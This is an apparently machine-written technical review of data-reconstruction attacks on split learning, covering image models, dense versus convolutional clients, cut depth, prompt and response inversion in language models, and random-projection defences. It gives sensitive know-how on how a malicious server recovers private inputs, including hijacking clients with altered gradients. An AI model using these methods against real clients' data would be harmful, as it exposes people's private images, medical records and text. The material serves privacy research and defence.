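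Reconstructions got worse when the server's data matched the client's less closely. When the server had only STL-10 and the client had Tiny ImageNet, about 190 of the client's 200 classes were new to the server. The reconstructions had altered colours and lacked some detail, but still resembled the originals. For medical images, the client had 10,015 photographs of skin lesions from the HAM10000 collection, and the server had a less diverse set of 900 from ISIC-2016. The attack produced recognisable lesions. Pasquini and colleagues tested only this direction, which they considered the harder one. For both experiments, they showed sample pictures but gave no scores.

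### Where mismatch breaks the attack

All of these mismatches stay within one broad kind of picture, such as faces, everyday objects or skin lesions. Wang and colleagues instead trained a decoder on FFHQ faces, using the public Stable Diffusion model as the client part, and applied it to the toy duck and the dog. The results were noticeably worse than those from a decoder trained on the client's own photographs. The face decoder did better on the two public figures, but it lost some of their features and they were still hard to recognise.

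Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on brain scans, where the decoder returned mostly black pictures with faint outlines. They attribute this to the scans' complex textures and subtle variations. If the decoder was again trained on FFHQ face images, as their description of the server's resources suggests, a simpler explanation is that a network trained on faces can't reconstruct brains. The search attack, which uses no auxiliary images, recovered blurred but visible structures.

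The SSIM scores for the brain scans are hard to interpret because a scan is largely black, so a dark picture matches much of it without revealing anything about the patient. The nearly black pictures scored 0.41, while the more informative ones from the search scored −0.23.

### Does success in many settings mean that the protocol leaks?

The attacks work on many datasets and networks, so the leak is not a quirk of CIFAR-10 or of one network. But the tests can't show whether the leak comes from split learning itself or from the kind of network people have used with it, because almost every experiment that rebuilt an image from activations used a client part made largely of convolutions. Convolutional layers preserve a picture's layout, which makes it easier for a decoder to rebuild the picture. Qiu and colleagues at Tsinghua list vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence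 of patches, as a target they have yet to test.

The number of datasets also overstates how independent they are. STL-10 and Tiny ImageNet come from ImageNet, as do many of the pictures in CINIC-10, and four other datasets consist of faces. Together, the datasets cover eight kinds of data: everyday photographs, faces, handwriting, clothing, skin lesions, brain scans, heartbeats and personal records. There is good evidence for reconstruction from activations for the first four kinds, only sample pictures for skin lesions, and very little evidence for the rest.

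Some of the successes also depended on tuning. SDAR used the same settings throughout vanilla split learning, which is good evidence that it is robust there, but in the U-shaped form Zhu and colleagues tried several settings for each dataset and network and reported the best. They also restarted a few runs that had failed to converge. A real server could rerun the attack on stored activations too, but it would have no originals to compare the results with. It could probably pick out the best face by eye, though choosing between two plausible heartbeats would be much harder.

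Published failures are rare, and most appear when one team uses another's attack as a baseline. Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version of PCAT because its code was not public, and UnSplit was so slow that they ran it only on the last batch of training. Such comparisons may make older attacks look weaker than they are. Papers that introduce an attack have the opposite bias, because they aim to show that it works. *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* does report that its own attack, FORA, failed almost completely at the last CIFAR-10 cut, but it calls the result an anomaly.

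Even if attacks failed reliably, that would not prove that a client is safe, as PCAT's result on STL-10 shows. The attacker may only have used the wrong method. A successful attack does establish that the activations contain at least as much information as the attack recovered.

The largest gap in this evidence is in health care. The health information exchanges' system handles clinical records and apparently sends only about 16 numbers for each, and none of the image experiments resembles it. EXACT uses tabular data, which is closer, but it attacks the gradients instead of the activations.

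## Does the client's architecture or the position of the cut change the leak?

Most of the image attacks so far targeted a convolutional client, whose activations keep the picture's layout. A fully connected (dense) layer can mix every pixel into every output and lose that layout. In *Just a Simple Transformation is Enough for Data Protection*, Semenov, Pichugin and colleagues (2024) argue that the attacks may succeed because the client has no dense layers, and they support this with a proof and experiments.

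### One set of activations, many possible images

Suppose the image with two pixels, (0.2, 0.8), goes through a client with two units and no ReLU. The first unit adds the pixels and the second subtracts the first pixel from the second, so the client sends (1.0, 0.6). A client whose units compute $1.4x_1 - 0.2x_2$ and $0.2x_1 + 1.4x_2$ sends the same values for the image (0.76, 0.32). If we plot each image as a point, the second is the first rotated by 53 degrees, and each unit's weights are rotated by the same angle.

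Training doesn't let the server tell the two cases apart. Suppose the server returns a gradient of 1 for the first unit and 0 for the second, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is 0.1. Each weight of the first unit falls by 0.1 times its pixel. In the first client, those weights go from (1, 1) to (0.98, 0.92), and the unit's output for the image it trained on becomes 0.932. In the second client, they go from (1.4, −0.2) to (1.324, −0.232), and the output for that client's image is also 0.932.

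The same thing happens with any number of pixels. Let $X$ hold one image per row, $W$ one unit's weights per column, and let $U$ be a rotation, so that $UU^\top$ leaves everything unchanged. Then

$$(XU)(U^\top W) = XW.$$

If the client uses all its images at every step, with learning rate $\gamma$ and gradients $G_1, \dots, G_k$ from the server, the activations after $k$ steps are

$$XW_{k+1} = XW_1 - \gamma\,XX^\top(G_1 + \dots + G_k).$$

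The matrix $XX^\top$ contains the dot product of every pair of images (multiply matching pixels and add up the results), and a rotation doesn't change dot products. Semenov and colleagues prove that the activations also stay the same when the client trains in batches or adds constant terms. Without prior knowledge of the images, the server therefore can't distinguish $X$ from any rotation of it. If the client drew its starting weights from a normal distribution with the same spread for every weight, the rotated starting weights are as likely as the real ones.

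A client can also rotate its images with a secret matrix before the first layer. Semenov and colleagues show that a malicious server then recovers only the rotated images, even if it knows the starting weights and sends false gradients. The rotation should reduce accuracy only slightly, because it has the same effect as starting from different random weights. But clients that take turns training one set of weights would all have to use the same rotation, and any of them could give it to the server.

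The proof covers gradient descent, with or without momentum, but not Adam, a popular method that divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of that weight's gradients. Rotating the weights combines them, which changes those measures, so the two clients' activations drift apart. Semenov and colleagues prove that Adam still approaches the same best loss if the loss function satisfies a growth condition. They also give a two-variable example that doesn't satisfy the condition, in which Adam finds the best solution before a 45-degree rotation but gets stuck in a worse one after it.

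They also extend the argument to deeper clients by applying the same rotation to the activations that enter a dense cut layer and to that layer's weights. This result has much less bearing on privacy, because the private image is the same in both versions and only the client's internal numbers differ. A decoder that maps activations to images doesn't need those numbers, just as it doesn't need the output order that Gupta and Raskar relied on to protect the client.

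### What happens when the server knows something about the images

In the two-pixel example, the first output fell from 1.0 to 0.932 after one update. A server that knows the learning rate, 0.1, can divide the fall of 0.068 by it to get 0.68, which is $0.2^2 + 0.8^2$. This gives the server the length of the image vector but not its direction. Suppose the server's auxiliary images show that the left pixel is always a quarter as bright as the right. If the left pixel is $a$, then $a^2 + (4a)^2 = 0.68$, so $a = 0.2$, and the server has the exact image without knowing the weights.

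Photographs have looser regularities than that, but these still rule out most rotations. A typical rotation of a photograph contains negative pixel values, which no camera produces. Shuffling the pixels counts as a rotation in this argument and keeps every value valid, but the result looks like static. A mirror image is harder to rule out because a reversed face is as plausible as the original. A dense client also lacks the fixed layout that would show which one is correct.

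Semenov and colleagues state that their proof applies only to a server with no prior knowledge. Such servers are rare. The proof does show that a server learns about a dense client's pixels partly from prior knowledge, and that it needs this knowledge to do so.

### Two attacks on dense clients

The experiments test UnSplit, which estimates the image and the client's weights together, and the feature-space hijacking attack, in which the server trains the client's layers to produce outputs that reveal its data. For UnSplit, each client held only the first layer of its network. The dense networks were a multilayer perceptron (a stack of dense layers) for images of handwritten digits and clothing, and MLP-Mixer for CIFAR-10. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches and applies the same dense layer to each.

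Semenov and colleagues score the reconstructions by MSE and by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the averages and covariances of a recognition network's activations on the original and rebuilt images. Lower scores on either measure mean the reconstructions are closer to the originals.

| Images | Client | MSE | FID | Model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Dense | 0.27 | 394 | 98.42% |
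| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.05 | 261 | 98.68% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Dense | 0.19 | 361 | 88.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.37 | 169 | 89.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | Dense (MLP-Mixer) | 1.398 | 423 | 89.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 0.056 | 455 | 93.61% |

On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the attack reconstructed recognisable images from the convolutional client but not from the dense one, even with the weight on smoothness raised as high as 100. It still matched the dense clients' activations almost perfectly. On CIFAR-10, the squared difference between the real activations and the attacker's was 0.000006 for the dense client and 0.004 for the convolutional one.

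This failure is expected, because UnSplit can adjust the weights as well as the images. A dense layer for MNIST has 784 weights for each output, so a server matching the activations of 64 images can find weights that fit almost any 64 images exactly. Smooth wrong images fit as well as smooth right ones. A convolution uses the same few weights at every position, so a wrong image usually leaves a mismatch that no choice of weights can remove. The failure is therefore due as much to UnSplit as to the client. An attack that fitted the activations of many thousands of images at once would have far less freedom to fit wrong ones.

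### How strong is the evidence?

MSE and FID rank the two clients differently. By MSE, the convolutional client leaks less on Fashion-MNIST, although its reconstructions were visibly better. Semenov and colleagues attribute this to differences in background brightness and prefer FID. On CIFAR-10, however, the dense client's reconstructions are slightly closer to the originals by FID than the convolutional client's. FID also compares whole sets of images rather than matched pairs, so a server that returned the private images in the wrong order would get a perfect score.

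The errors that Semenov and colleagues report are also hard to interpret, because they were measured on normalised images and the paper doesn't give the error for a blank picture. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.056 would be barely better than a blank CIFAR-10 picture, which would fit the poor FID of 455. If the pixel values instead have a variance of 1, an error of 0.056 would mean a close copy, and the FID would be hard to explain. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's decisions, recommends reporting a reconstruction as an improvement over what the attacker's prior alone would give.

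They also couldn't fully reproduce UnSplit. Its reconstructions from convolutional clients got much worse at deeper cuts, so they compared single-layer clients. Zhu and colleagues had similar trouble with it on a ResNet-20. Because UnSplit fails on many convolutional clients, its results can't establish that dense clients are special.

Semenov and colleagues ran a control experiment that may not show what they intended. Their multilayer perceptron has 2.9 million weights, 64 times as many as the convolutional network, so they repeated the attacks on a dense model with only 7,850. Both attacks failed again, and accuracy fell to 92.6% on MNIST. They describe this model as having two layers, but a single layer from 784 pixels to ten outputs has exactly 7,850 weights and constants. If the client held that layer, the client sent only ten numbers per image, which would protect the image whatever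 kind of layer produced them.

In the hijacking attack, the server did have a prior, because it held public images of the same kind as the client's. Its encoder and decoder rebuilt those public images equally well whichever client it was attacking. The server recovered private MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images from a residual convolutional client, but failed completely against dense clients of one or more layers, even when Semenov and colleagues varied the server's own networks from convolutional to dense.

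The adversarial training failed. The discriminator was meant to make the client's activations resemble the encoder's, but the client learned to send nearly the same few sets of activations for every image, so the decoder returned a few typical items of clothing whatever the input. This is a common failure in training with a discriminator, and the rotation proof doesn't predict it. A dense layer with at least as many outputs as pixels can copy the image unchanged, so a server that controls its gradients could in principle train it to do so. A more stable way of training the discriminator might be enough to make the attack work.

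Hijacking may work on dense clients with other data, though the evidence is indirect. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* (2023) covers recommendation models whose client layers are each a linear layer followed by a ReLU. It tests hijacking while the client adds different amounts of noise, and recommends a fairly high amount based on the reconstruction error. That advice would make little sense if the attack recovered nothing from dense clients even without noise.

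Semenov and colleagues didn't test passive attacks that use both public images and everything the client sends, such as SDAR and FORA. These are the natural next test because they supply the prior that the proof leaves out. For a single linear layer, many wrong surrogates would match the average and covariance of the activations. Finer statistics can rule out many of these, because pixel values in photographs don't follow a normal distribution. In principle, a discriminator compares all of these statistics at once, but only an experiment can show whether it would learn to do so or collapse as it did in the hijack.

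A dense layer with enough outputs also gives no protection once the server has the client's weights. Semenov and colleagues don't expect their approach to help much with language models, whose inputs are words rather than continuous values. *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models* (2026) describes attacks that rebuild text from such models, which contain many dense layers.

Semenov and colleagues show that results on convolutional clients can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of client. The claim that splitting alone doesn't make any ordinary architecture safe still stands, though for dense image clients it rests more on reasoning than on successful attacks. Their work also doesn't affect the claim that some information must cross the cut.

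### Moving the cut deeper

Many designers treat the depth of the cut as a privacy setting. *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models* gives the usual reasoning that a deeper cut may leave less redundant information in the activations, while a shallower one requires less memory and computation on the client. The paper leaves open how to choose the best cut for a given network.

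The reasoning holds to some extent for passive attacks. Zhu and colleagues tested the SDAR and PCAT attacks at four cuts of a ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. The activation counts in the table follow from the network's standard design.

| Blocks held by the client | Client's share of the weights | Numbers sent per image | SDAR's MSE | PCAT's MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 9 | 11% | 8,192 | 0.0084 | 0.0237 |
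| 5 of 9 | 18% | 8,192 | 0.0118 | 0.0337 |
| 6 of 9 | 24% | 8,192 | 0.0140 | 0.0382 |
| 7 of 9 | 46% | 4,096 | 0.0212 | 0.0568 |

Both attacks' errors rose about two and a half times between the first cut and the last. Part of the rise comes from sending fewer numbers, because the seventh block halves the size of the message, and the errors jumped by about half there. But SDAR's error also rose by two-thirds over the first three cuts, where the message size didn't change. Each extra block gives the surrogate more to imitate, leaves fewer weights in the server part to guide it, and may also discard some detail. The experiment can't separate these causes.

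SDAR did slightly better at the deepest of these cuts than PCAT did at the shallowest, so the better attack offset the protection from three extra blocks on the client.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the client all nine blocks, which leaves the server with 650 weights. SDAR's error was still falling when training ended, and they conclude that giving the client more layers is not a workable defence. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion because it doesn't show where the error would settle. The client's workload is a stronger argument against the defence, since a client that runs every convolution has little use for a server.

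Even at the deepest cut Zhu and colleagues use in vanilla split learning, the client sends far more numbers than the prediction needs. In the standard design, the last block outputs 64 grids of 8×8 values, and the next step averages each grid to a single number before the final layer. Zhu and colleagues put this averaging step on the server, so the client sends all 4,096 values, although it could compute the 64 averages itself with almost no work and send only those.

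Zhu and colleagues doubled or halved the number of filters in every layer of the network, cut it after seven blocks, and found that the SDAR attack rebuilt CIFAR-100 images better from wider clients, which send more values. They point out that earlier attacks looked stronger partly because their targets were wide and shallow. Gao and Zhang, for example, tested PCAT on networks with up to 512 filters per layer and clients of at most four convolutional layers.

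FORA and the attack that Maeng and colleagues tested also failed at each one's deepest cut, so attacks on image models do not succeed equally well at every cut.

### Why hijacking depends less on depth

Pasquini and colleagues ran their hijacking attack at four cut depths on four datasets, and the final reconstruction error hardly changed with depth. A deeper client mainly took longer to hijack. They used the deepest cut in their remaining experiments because it was the hardest for the attacker and matched the usual advice to split learning users.

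The difference from passive attacks makes sense because deep layers in honest training can drop detail that doesn't help with the task, and a passive server only receives what is left. A hijacking server replaces the task, so it can train the client to keep the detail. Extra layers slow this attack down without training the client to discard the image. Depth could still help indirectly, since a slower attack gives a client that checks its gradients more time to notice. It would also help if the deeper cut were too narrow to carry the image.

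This makes a deeper cut a poor defence against a malicious server, and designers have other reasons to avoid one. *Secure Split Learning against Property Inference, Data Reconstruction, and Feature Space Hijacking* finds that the position of the cut makes little difference to how well its recommendation models work. It recommends cutting after the first layer to reduce the client's computation, but passive attacks on image models work best at that position.

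### Choosing a cut by attacking it

Some leaks grow with depth. A membership inference attack tests whether a particular record was in the training data, which can be sensitive, such as when every patient in the data has the same disease. *Mitigating Membership Inference in Intermediate Representations with Differentially Private Training* (2026) reports that these attacks are more accurate on the outputs of deeper layers. The attacker needs a candidate record and its activations, which a split-learning server can't simply request. But in split inference, a device could send activations for an image that was in the training set, and a deeper cut could then make the image harder to reconstruct but its membership easier to detect.

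Depth alone is thus an unreliable guide, and some designers test each possible cut instead. *PrivaDE* (2025) describes a system that lets buyers in data marketplaces assess data before paying. The first part of the model runs inside a cryptographic protocol, the data owner runs the middle part, and the model owner runs the rest on the activations it receives. To place the second cut, the system tries to rebuild images from the activations at each candidate layer and accepts a layer when the rebuilt images' SSIM with the originals falls below 0.3.

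Running an attack at a candidate cut layer measures the leak for the actual network and data, which the layer's depth doesn't. But the result depends on which attack the designers run, and a weak one such as UnSplit could make almost any layer look safe. The server can also store the activations and attack them again when someone publishes a better method.

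## Do language models leak at the cut in the same way?

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. A stack of transformer blocks then updates each token's list. In every block, an attention layer mixes in information from other tokens, and dense layers process each token's list separately. In the models discussed here, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

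The client sends one list of activations per token. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) splits the public model Mistral 7B between a local computer and a rented server. Each token's list has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits, or 65,536 bits. Mistral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so 15 bits are enough to identify one, and each list can hold far more information than is needed to identify its token.

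Text also differs from images in that its tokens are discrete. An image is still recognisable when every pixel is slightly wrong, but an attacker reconstructing text has to match each guess to the nearest token. The attacker recovers the word exactly if that token is the right one, and gets the wrong word if it isn't.

### The case that language models are safer

In *Is Split Learning Privacy-Preserving for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models?*, Yao and Li adapted UnSplit, the attack that guesses the client's inputs and weights together. An attacker can't adjust a token gradually, so Yao and Li adjusted embeddings and then replaced each one with the token whose embedding was nearest. Their attacking server started from the model's published weights because the client was fine-tuning a public model.

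With one transformer block on the client, the attack recovered 82.6% of the tokens from GPT-2 in the first training step, 36.1% from Llama 2 and 11.7% from Qwen 1.5. In the second step, after the client had updated its weights once, the attack recovered less than 3% from each of the six models tested. When the client trained only small added matrices, a common way to save memory, the attack recovered at most 11.7% in the second step. Yao and Li concluded that split learning can preserve privacy when people fine-tune large language models.

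They gave three reasons. Dropout, which sets random activations to zero during training, makes the client's output vary from run to run. Language models are large, so the server has more weights to guess. Different inputs can also produce the same activations, and the longer the text, the more possible inputs there are.

The paper's own experiments suggest that the attack was weak, not that the activations lacked the information. With dropout off, second-step accuracy on GPT-2 rose to over 80%. Accuracy was also over 80% on 128-token texts, but below 1% on 256-token texts. In GPT-2, later tokens don't affect the activations of earlier ones, so a server could attack a long text one piece at a time.

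The second-step failure is also surprising because the client had barely changed. It trained with AdamW at a learning rate of 0.000005, and AdamW's first step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate. The attack adjusted its own copy of the weights for up to 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, 200 times the client's. A server that kept the published weights would have had an almost exact copy of the client. Yao and Li propose running the first step on public text as a defence, but this protects only one batch if later steps are vulnerable to a better attack.

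They also blamed layer normalisation, arguing that the server doesn't know the averages the client computed over its training data. But layer normalisation computes the mean and spread from each token's own activations, so a copy with the same weights would reproduce them.

### Different prompts give different activations

In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same activations, even at the last token alone. The theorem covers transformers with a finite vocabulary and a limit on prompt length. It assumes that the starting weights are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, that training takes a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and that every component is real-analytic. Real-analytic functions are very smooth, so GELU, a common activation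 function, qualifies but ReLU does not.

Suppose a model had one weight $\theta$, and its final activation was $\theta$ for one prompt and $\theta^2$ for another. The two activations would match only if $\theta$ were exactly 0 or 1, which has zero probability when $\theta$ is drawn from a continuous distribution. For a real transformer, Nikolaou and colleagues treat the squared distance between the two prompts' activations as a function of all the weights. This function is real-analytic, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero probability. They rule out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. A gradient step changes the distribution of the weights, but they show that it can't give positive probability to the set where the activations match.

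Someone could still build a model that produces the same activations for different prompts, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The theorem also doesn't establish how far apart the activations are, and practical models are often trained with Adam variants instead of plain gradient descent. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore compared every pair among 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion in total, and found none with matching activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.620 after the last, both well above their match threshold of one millionth.

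Their recovery procedure, SipIt, needs the client's weights and the activations at every position. Suppose the prompt is "the cat sat". The first token's activations depend only on that token, so the server runs candidate tokens through the client part until one reproduces them. It then keeps "the" fixed and tries candidates for the second position, continuing until it has recovered the whole prompt. A ten-token prompt for Llama 3.1 8B has $128{,}255^{10}$ possibilities, but SipIt needs at most 1.3 million trials. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first, and on average it found the right token after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

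It recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds each on average. It also recovered every token from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with weights rounded to four bits. Recovery still works when the activations contain errors, as long as the errors are less than half the distance between the two closest candidates.

### Recovering the whole prompt at once

*What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a simpler attack, ActInv, for split inference. The server has the model's weights, including the client's part. It starts with the embeddings of random tokens and runs them through the client's blocks. It adjusts all the embeddings together, over 2,000 steps, until the resulting activations match those the client sent. Finally, it replaces each embedding with the nearest token in the vocabulary.

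Fan and colleagues tested a token reconstruction attack on six Qwen3 and four Falcon3 models, with the first five blocks on the client. They used general questions averaging 36 tokens and medical questions averaging 112. Precision, the share of reconstructed tokens that were correct, was between 95.7% and 100% for every model on both sets. Recall, the share of original tokens that the attack recovered, was at least 92%.

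With Qwen3-8B, the attack averaged 99.5% on the general questions, compared with 43.1% for a trained decoder that didn't search. SipIt and ActInv both reached 99.7% accuracy, but ActInv took 0.78 minutes per prompt and SipIt took 4.92. For that comparison, Fan and colleagues cut each prompt to a tenth of its length, about four tokens, so it is weak evidence about long text. Other evidence favours SipIt on speed. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* found that SipIt took 0.65 seconds per token on GPT-2 Small, and that a search without trial tokens at each step was at least 27 times slower.

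Fan and colleagues argue that the injectivity theorem guarantees that their attack works in principle, since identical activations imply identical inputs. But the theorem applies only to prompts made of real tokens, and ActInv searches over arbitrary lists of numbers. A list that corresponds to no token could give the same activations as the true prompt, and the token nearest to it might be the wrong one. The attack's results suggest that this rarely happens in the first five blocks.

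### Can some layers resist inversion?

Fan and colleagues also tried to measure how hard each layer is to invert by how much inverting it magnifies errors. They call this the perturbation amplification factor, and a high value should mean that a layer resists reconstruction. In Falcon3-1B it ranged from 0.116 to 5.281. The first normalisation layer scored 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Activation functions scored low in all four models tested, which they took to explain why nonlinearity doesn't stop the attack.

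The formula doesn't seem to measure this amplification. It is

$$\mathrm{PAF} = \mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_i \left|\frac{\lVert J\rVert_2\cos\theta_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_i+1}}\right|,$$

where $J$ is the matrix of the layer's slopes, $\sigma_i$ are the eigenvalues of $JJ^\top$, and $\theta_i$ is the angle between the error $\delta$, mapped through $J$, and the $i$-th eigenvector. For a layer that multiplies one number by 0.1, it gives $0.1/\sqrt{1.01}$, or about 0.1, although the true amplification is 10. A nearly flat layer scores close to zero, yet it is among the hardest to invert.

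Fan and colleagues' check also suggests that the measure ranks layers roughly backwards. They removed one layer at a time and attacked the remaining model, expecting the attack to do better without a high-scoring layer. Instead, the correlation between a layer's score and the attack's success without that layer was negative in all four models, from −0.59 to −0.81. The low scores for activation functions therefore don't explain why the attack works, though the attack's results don't depend on the measure.

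### Text in the last layer

In image classifiers, the last layers usually reveal much less of the input than the first. GPT-2 Small still has a separate vector of 768 numbers for every token at its last layer, and *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* reports recovering prompts from these vectors. The attacker has the model's weights and recovers the tokens from left to right. At each position, it adjusts an embedding until the predicted activations match the real ones, then tests the tokens nearest to that embedding.

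With 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, the attack recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%, at 27.5 seconds per token. In most errors, the right token was just outside the list of candidates. Some searches matched the activations closely but still chose the wrong token, which Fan and colleagues' argument from injectivity does not rule out.

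The attack's errors were mostly on common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and commas. Their embeddings lie close together, so a small inaccuracy is enough to select the wrong one. Names, technical terms and digits are further apart, and the attack recovered them almost perfectly. An average accuracy score can therefore understate the risk, since a medical note missing only its common words would still reveal private details.

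The attacker can also tell whether it has succeeded without seeing the original prompt. It runs each chosen token through the model and compares the activations with the real ones. A correct prompt matches almost perfectly, while one wrong token causes a mismatch that grows at later positions. After ten tokens, the mismatch in the two cases differed by about ten orders of magnitude. A server reconstructing images with a surrogate client can't check its result this way, because the surrogate may be wrong.

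### When the server lacks the client's weights

All of these attacks use the client's exact weights or, in Yao and Li's case, a published starting point. Cunningham studied a split-inference system in which the server is supposed to have neither. The local computer keeps the embeddings and the same number of blocks from the start and end of the model, and the server runs the rest. Cunningham trained a small decoder on about 880 pairs of activations and tokens and tested it on 221 others. It recovered 58.8% of the tokens with two blocks before the cut, 44.3% with four, 44.8% with six and 34.8% with eight. Always guessing common tokens would score 3% to 5%.

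Results varied by about ten percentage points between runs, so the two middle scores are indistinguishable and the trend is uncertain. The decoder was also trained on at most 880 of the 32,000 tokens, and it predicted each position separately, without checking whether the words made sense together. Cunningham calls the scores a lower bound for these reasons.

This attacker was weaker than the others in some respects, but its training pairs came from the client's real first blocks. A server could produce such pairs only by running its own text through those blocks or a good copy of them. *Unveiling the Depth-Performance Dilemma in Split-Federated Fine-tuning of LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of decoder to measure leakage from GPT-2 and Llama 3, and describes its assumptions as worst-case. Cunningham's figures are therefore better evidence of what a weak decoder can recover than of what a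 server could recover without knowing the client part.

Transformers consist largely of dense layers, so the attacks on text show that inputs can leak without convolutions. These attacks don't contradict Semenov and colleagues' proof about dense image clients, because the proof assumes a server with no prior knowledge, and a language-model server usually has the vocabulary, the embeddings and the starting weights. Each token also keeps its own activations, in order, so the dense layers don't scramble the text as they can an image.

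If the activations are still close to the embeddings, a server can identify most tokens by finding each activation's closest embedding in the public table. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) prevents this direct comparison by having the client work in secretly rotated coordinates, but notes that an attacker might still recover the rotation.

### Responses leak as well as prompts

In vanilla split inference, the server generates each word of the response, so it can read the response directly. The U-shaped form is meant to prevent this by keeping the last layers with the client. *From Prompts to Responses* (Gu, Ye and Liu, 2026) tests an attack on that form after the client has fine-tuned the model. The client held the first four layers and the last four. The server had the published weights of those layers, but not the fine-tuned ones, and 50 example texts.

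The attack uses both cuts:

1. The server runs the activations it sends to the client through the published last layers, which gives a rough version of the response.
2. It trains a small model on the 50 examples to guess the prompt from the activations that the client sent.
3. It refines both guesses, adjusting their embeddings until the published first layers reproduce the client's activations. It works through the text 50 tokens at a time, then refines the whole text.

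The last step can improve the response as well as the prompt because the client feeds each generated token back through its first layers.

Gu and colleagues scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases two texts share, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average of the prompt and response scores was between 0.80 and 0.99 across three models and three sets of questions (financial, medical and general). On the financial questions, the published last layers alone gave response scores of 0.80 to 0.86 but revealed almost nothing about the prompt.

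Keeping more layers with the client protected the prompt more than the response. These are the scores for Llama 3.2 3B on the financial questions:

| Client's layers at each end | Prompt | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.954 | 0.946 |
| 4 | 0.844 | 0.891 |
| 5 | 0.726 | 0.842 |
| 6 | 0.623 | 0.828 |

Fan and colleagues also found that deeper cuts leaked less, but they had set half the activations to zero. On the general questions, ActInv's precision fell from 99.8% with two client blocks to 77.7% with seven. In both tests, the server still recovered most of the text at the deepest cut.

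The results also depend heavily on how the attacker searches. A plain search without the two initial guesses scored below 0.01 on Llama 3.2 3B, although ActInv succeeded on other models starting from random tokens. ActInv had the exact weights, took larger steps and used a different distance measure. Any of these could explain the gap.

### Attacks during fine-tuning

Cunningham suggests that a client could fine-tune its layers so that the server no longer has a usable copy of them. Gu and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary fine-tuning isn't enough, because it leaves the weights close to the published ones. Their test slightly favoured the attacker, since the 50 examples came from the client's own training set. With fewer examples the initial guesses got worse, but the final reconstruction changed little as long as the server had a few.

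These attacks targeted the finished model, and there is less evidence about attacks during training. Dropout then disturbs the activations and the weights change at every step, which may make attacks harder. But the server receives activations for the same document on every pass through the data, so it can attack whichever set is easiest to match. The client also computes the first batch's activations with the published weights, before any updates.

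The server also handles the gradient for each token's activations, which gives it a second source of information about the same words. *LLM-Attack Suite* (2026) describes this gradient as the derivative of the loss on the next token. BiSR combines activations and gradients, but Gu and colleagues had to leave out its gradient step because generating a response involves no gradients. Their scores for BiSR, from 0.32 to 0.85, therefore don't show how well it works during training.

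A malicious server could instead alter the gradients it returns. Yao and Li excluded this attack because it would damage the fine-tuned model and the client would notice. That argument is weaker for a server that alters the gradients only briefly, since the published weights already give it most of what it needs to read the text.

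## Does sending fewer numbers stop reconstruction?

The leak occurs at the cut, so a client could reduce it by changing only what it sends there. The same change would work with almost any network. The simplest change is to send fewer numbers. In the ResNet-18 example, the client sends 4,096 activations for an image of 3,072 numbers. If it sent 512, the server would have 512 equations for 3,072 unknowns, and infinitely many arrays of pixel values would satisfy them. Sending fewer numbers would also save bandwidth. Cihangiroglu and colleagues calculate that sending an eighth as many cuts the traffic for five clients from 153 gigabytes to 19.

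Counting equations exaggerates the protection, because hardly any of the pixel arrays that fit the 512 numbers look like photographs. The 512 numbers can also amount to a long message, since at four bytes each they take up 16,384 bits, two-thirds as many as the raw image.

### LightSplit's random projection

LightSplit, the defence that Cihangiroglu and colleagues propose, multiplies the activations $z$ by a fixed matrix $R$ with 4,096 rows and 512 columns. The client sends

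$$\tilde z = R^\top z,$$

so each number it sends is a weighted sum of all 4,096 activations. The server fills the matrix with random numbers before training starts, then adjusts the columns so that each has length 1 and all are at right angles to one another. Every client gets the same matrix, and nobody trains it. It holds about 2.1 million numbers, 25 times as many as the weights in the larger of the two client parts they tested.

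Suppose the client has only two activations, (3, 1), and the matrix has one column, (0.6, 0.8). The client sends $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6$. The server multiplies the column by 2.6 and gets (1.56, 2.08), the closest multiple of that column to (3, 1). The client never sends the difference, (1.44, −1.08). Activations of (−1, 4) would also have produced 2.6.

This "lift-back" gives the server 4,096 numbers again, so the server's layers need no redesign. A second version, LightSplit-L, replaces the fixed lift-back with a small network that the server trains. Both versions start from the same 512 numbers, so neither can recover what the client discarded. The server also sends the gradient back as 512 numbers, which the client multiplies by $R$ before continuing backpropagation.

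The model can still classify the images because a random projection roughly preserves the distances between them. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma states that, for $n$ examples with activations of $d$ numbers each, a random projection to $k$ numbers very probably satisfies

$$(1-\varepsilon)\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{k}\,\lVert \tilde z_i - \tilde z_j\rVert^2 \;\le\; (1+\varepsilon)\lVert z_i - z_j\rVert^2$$

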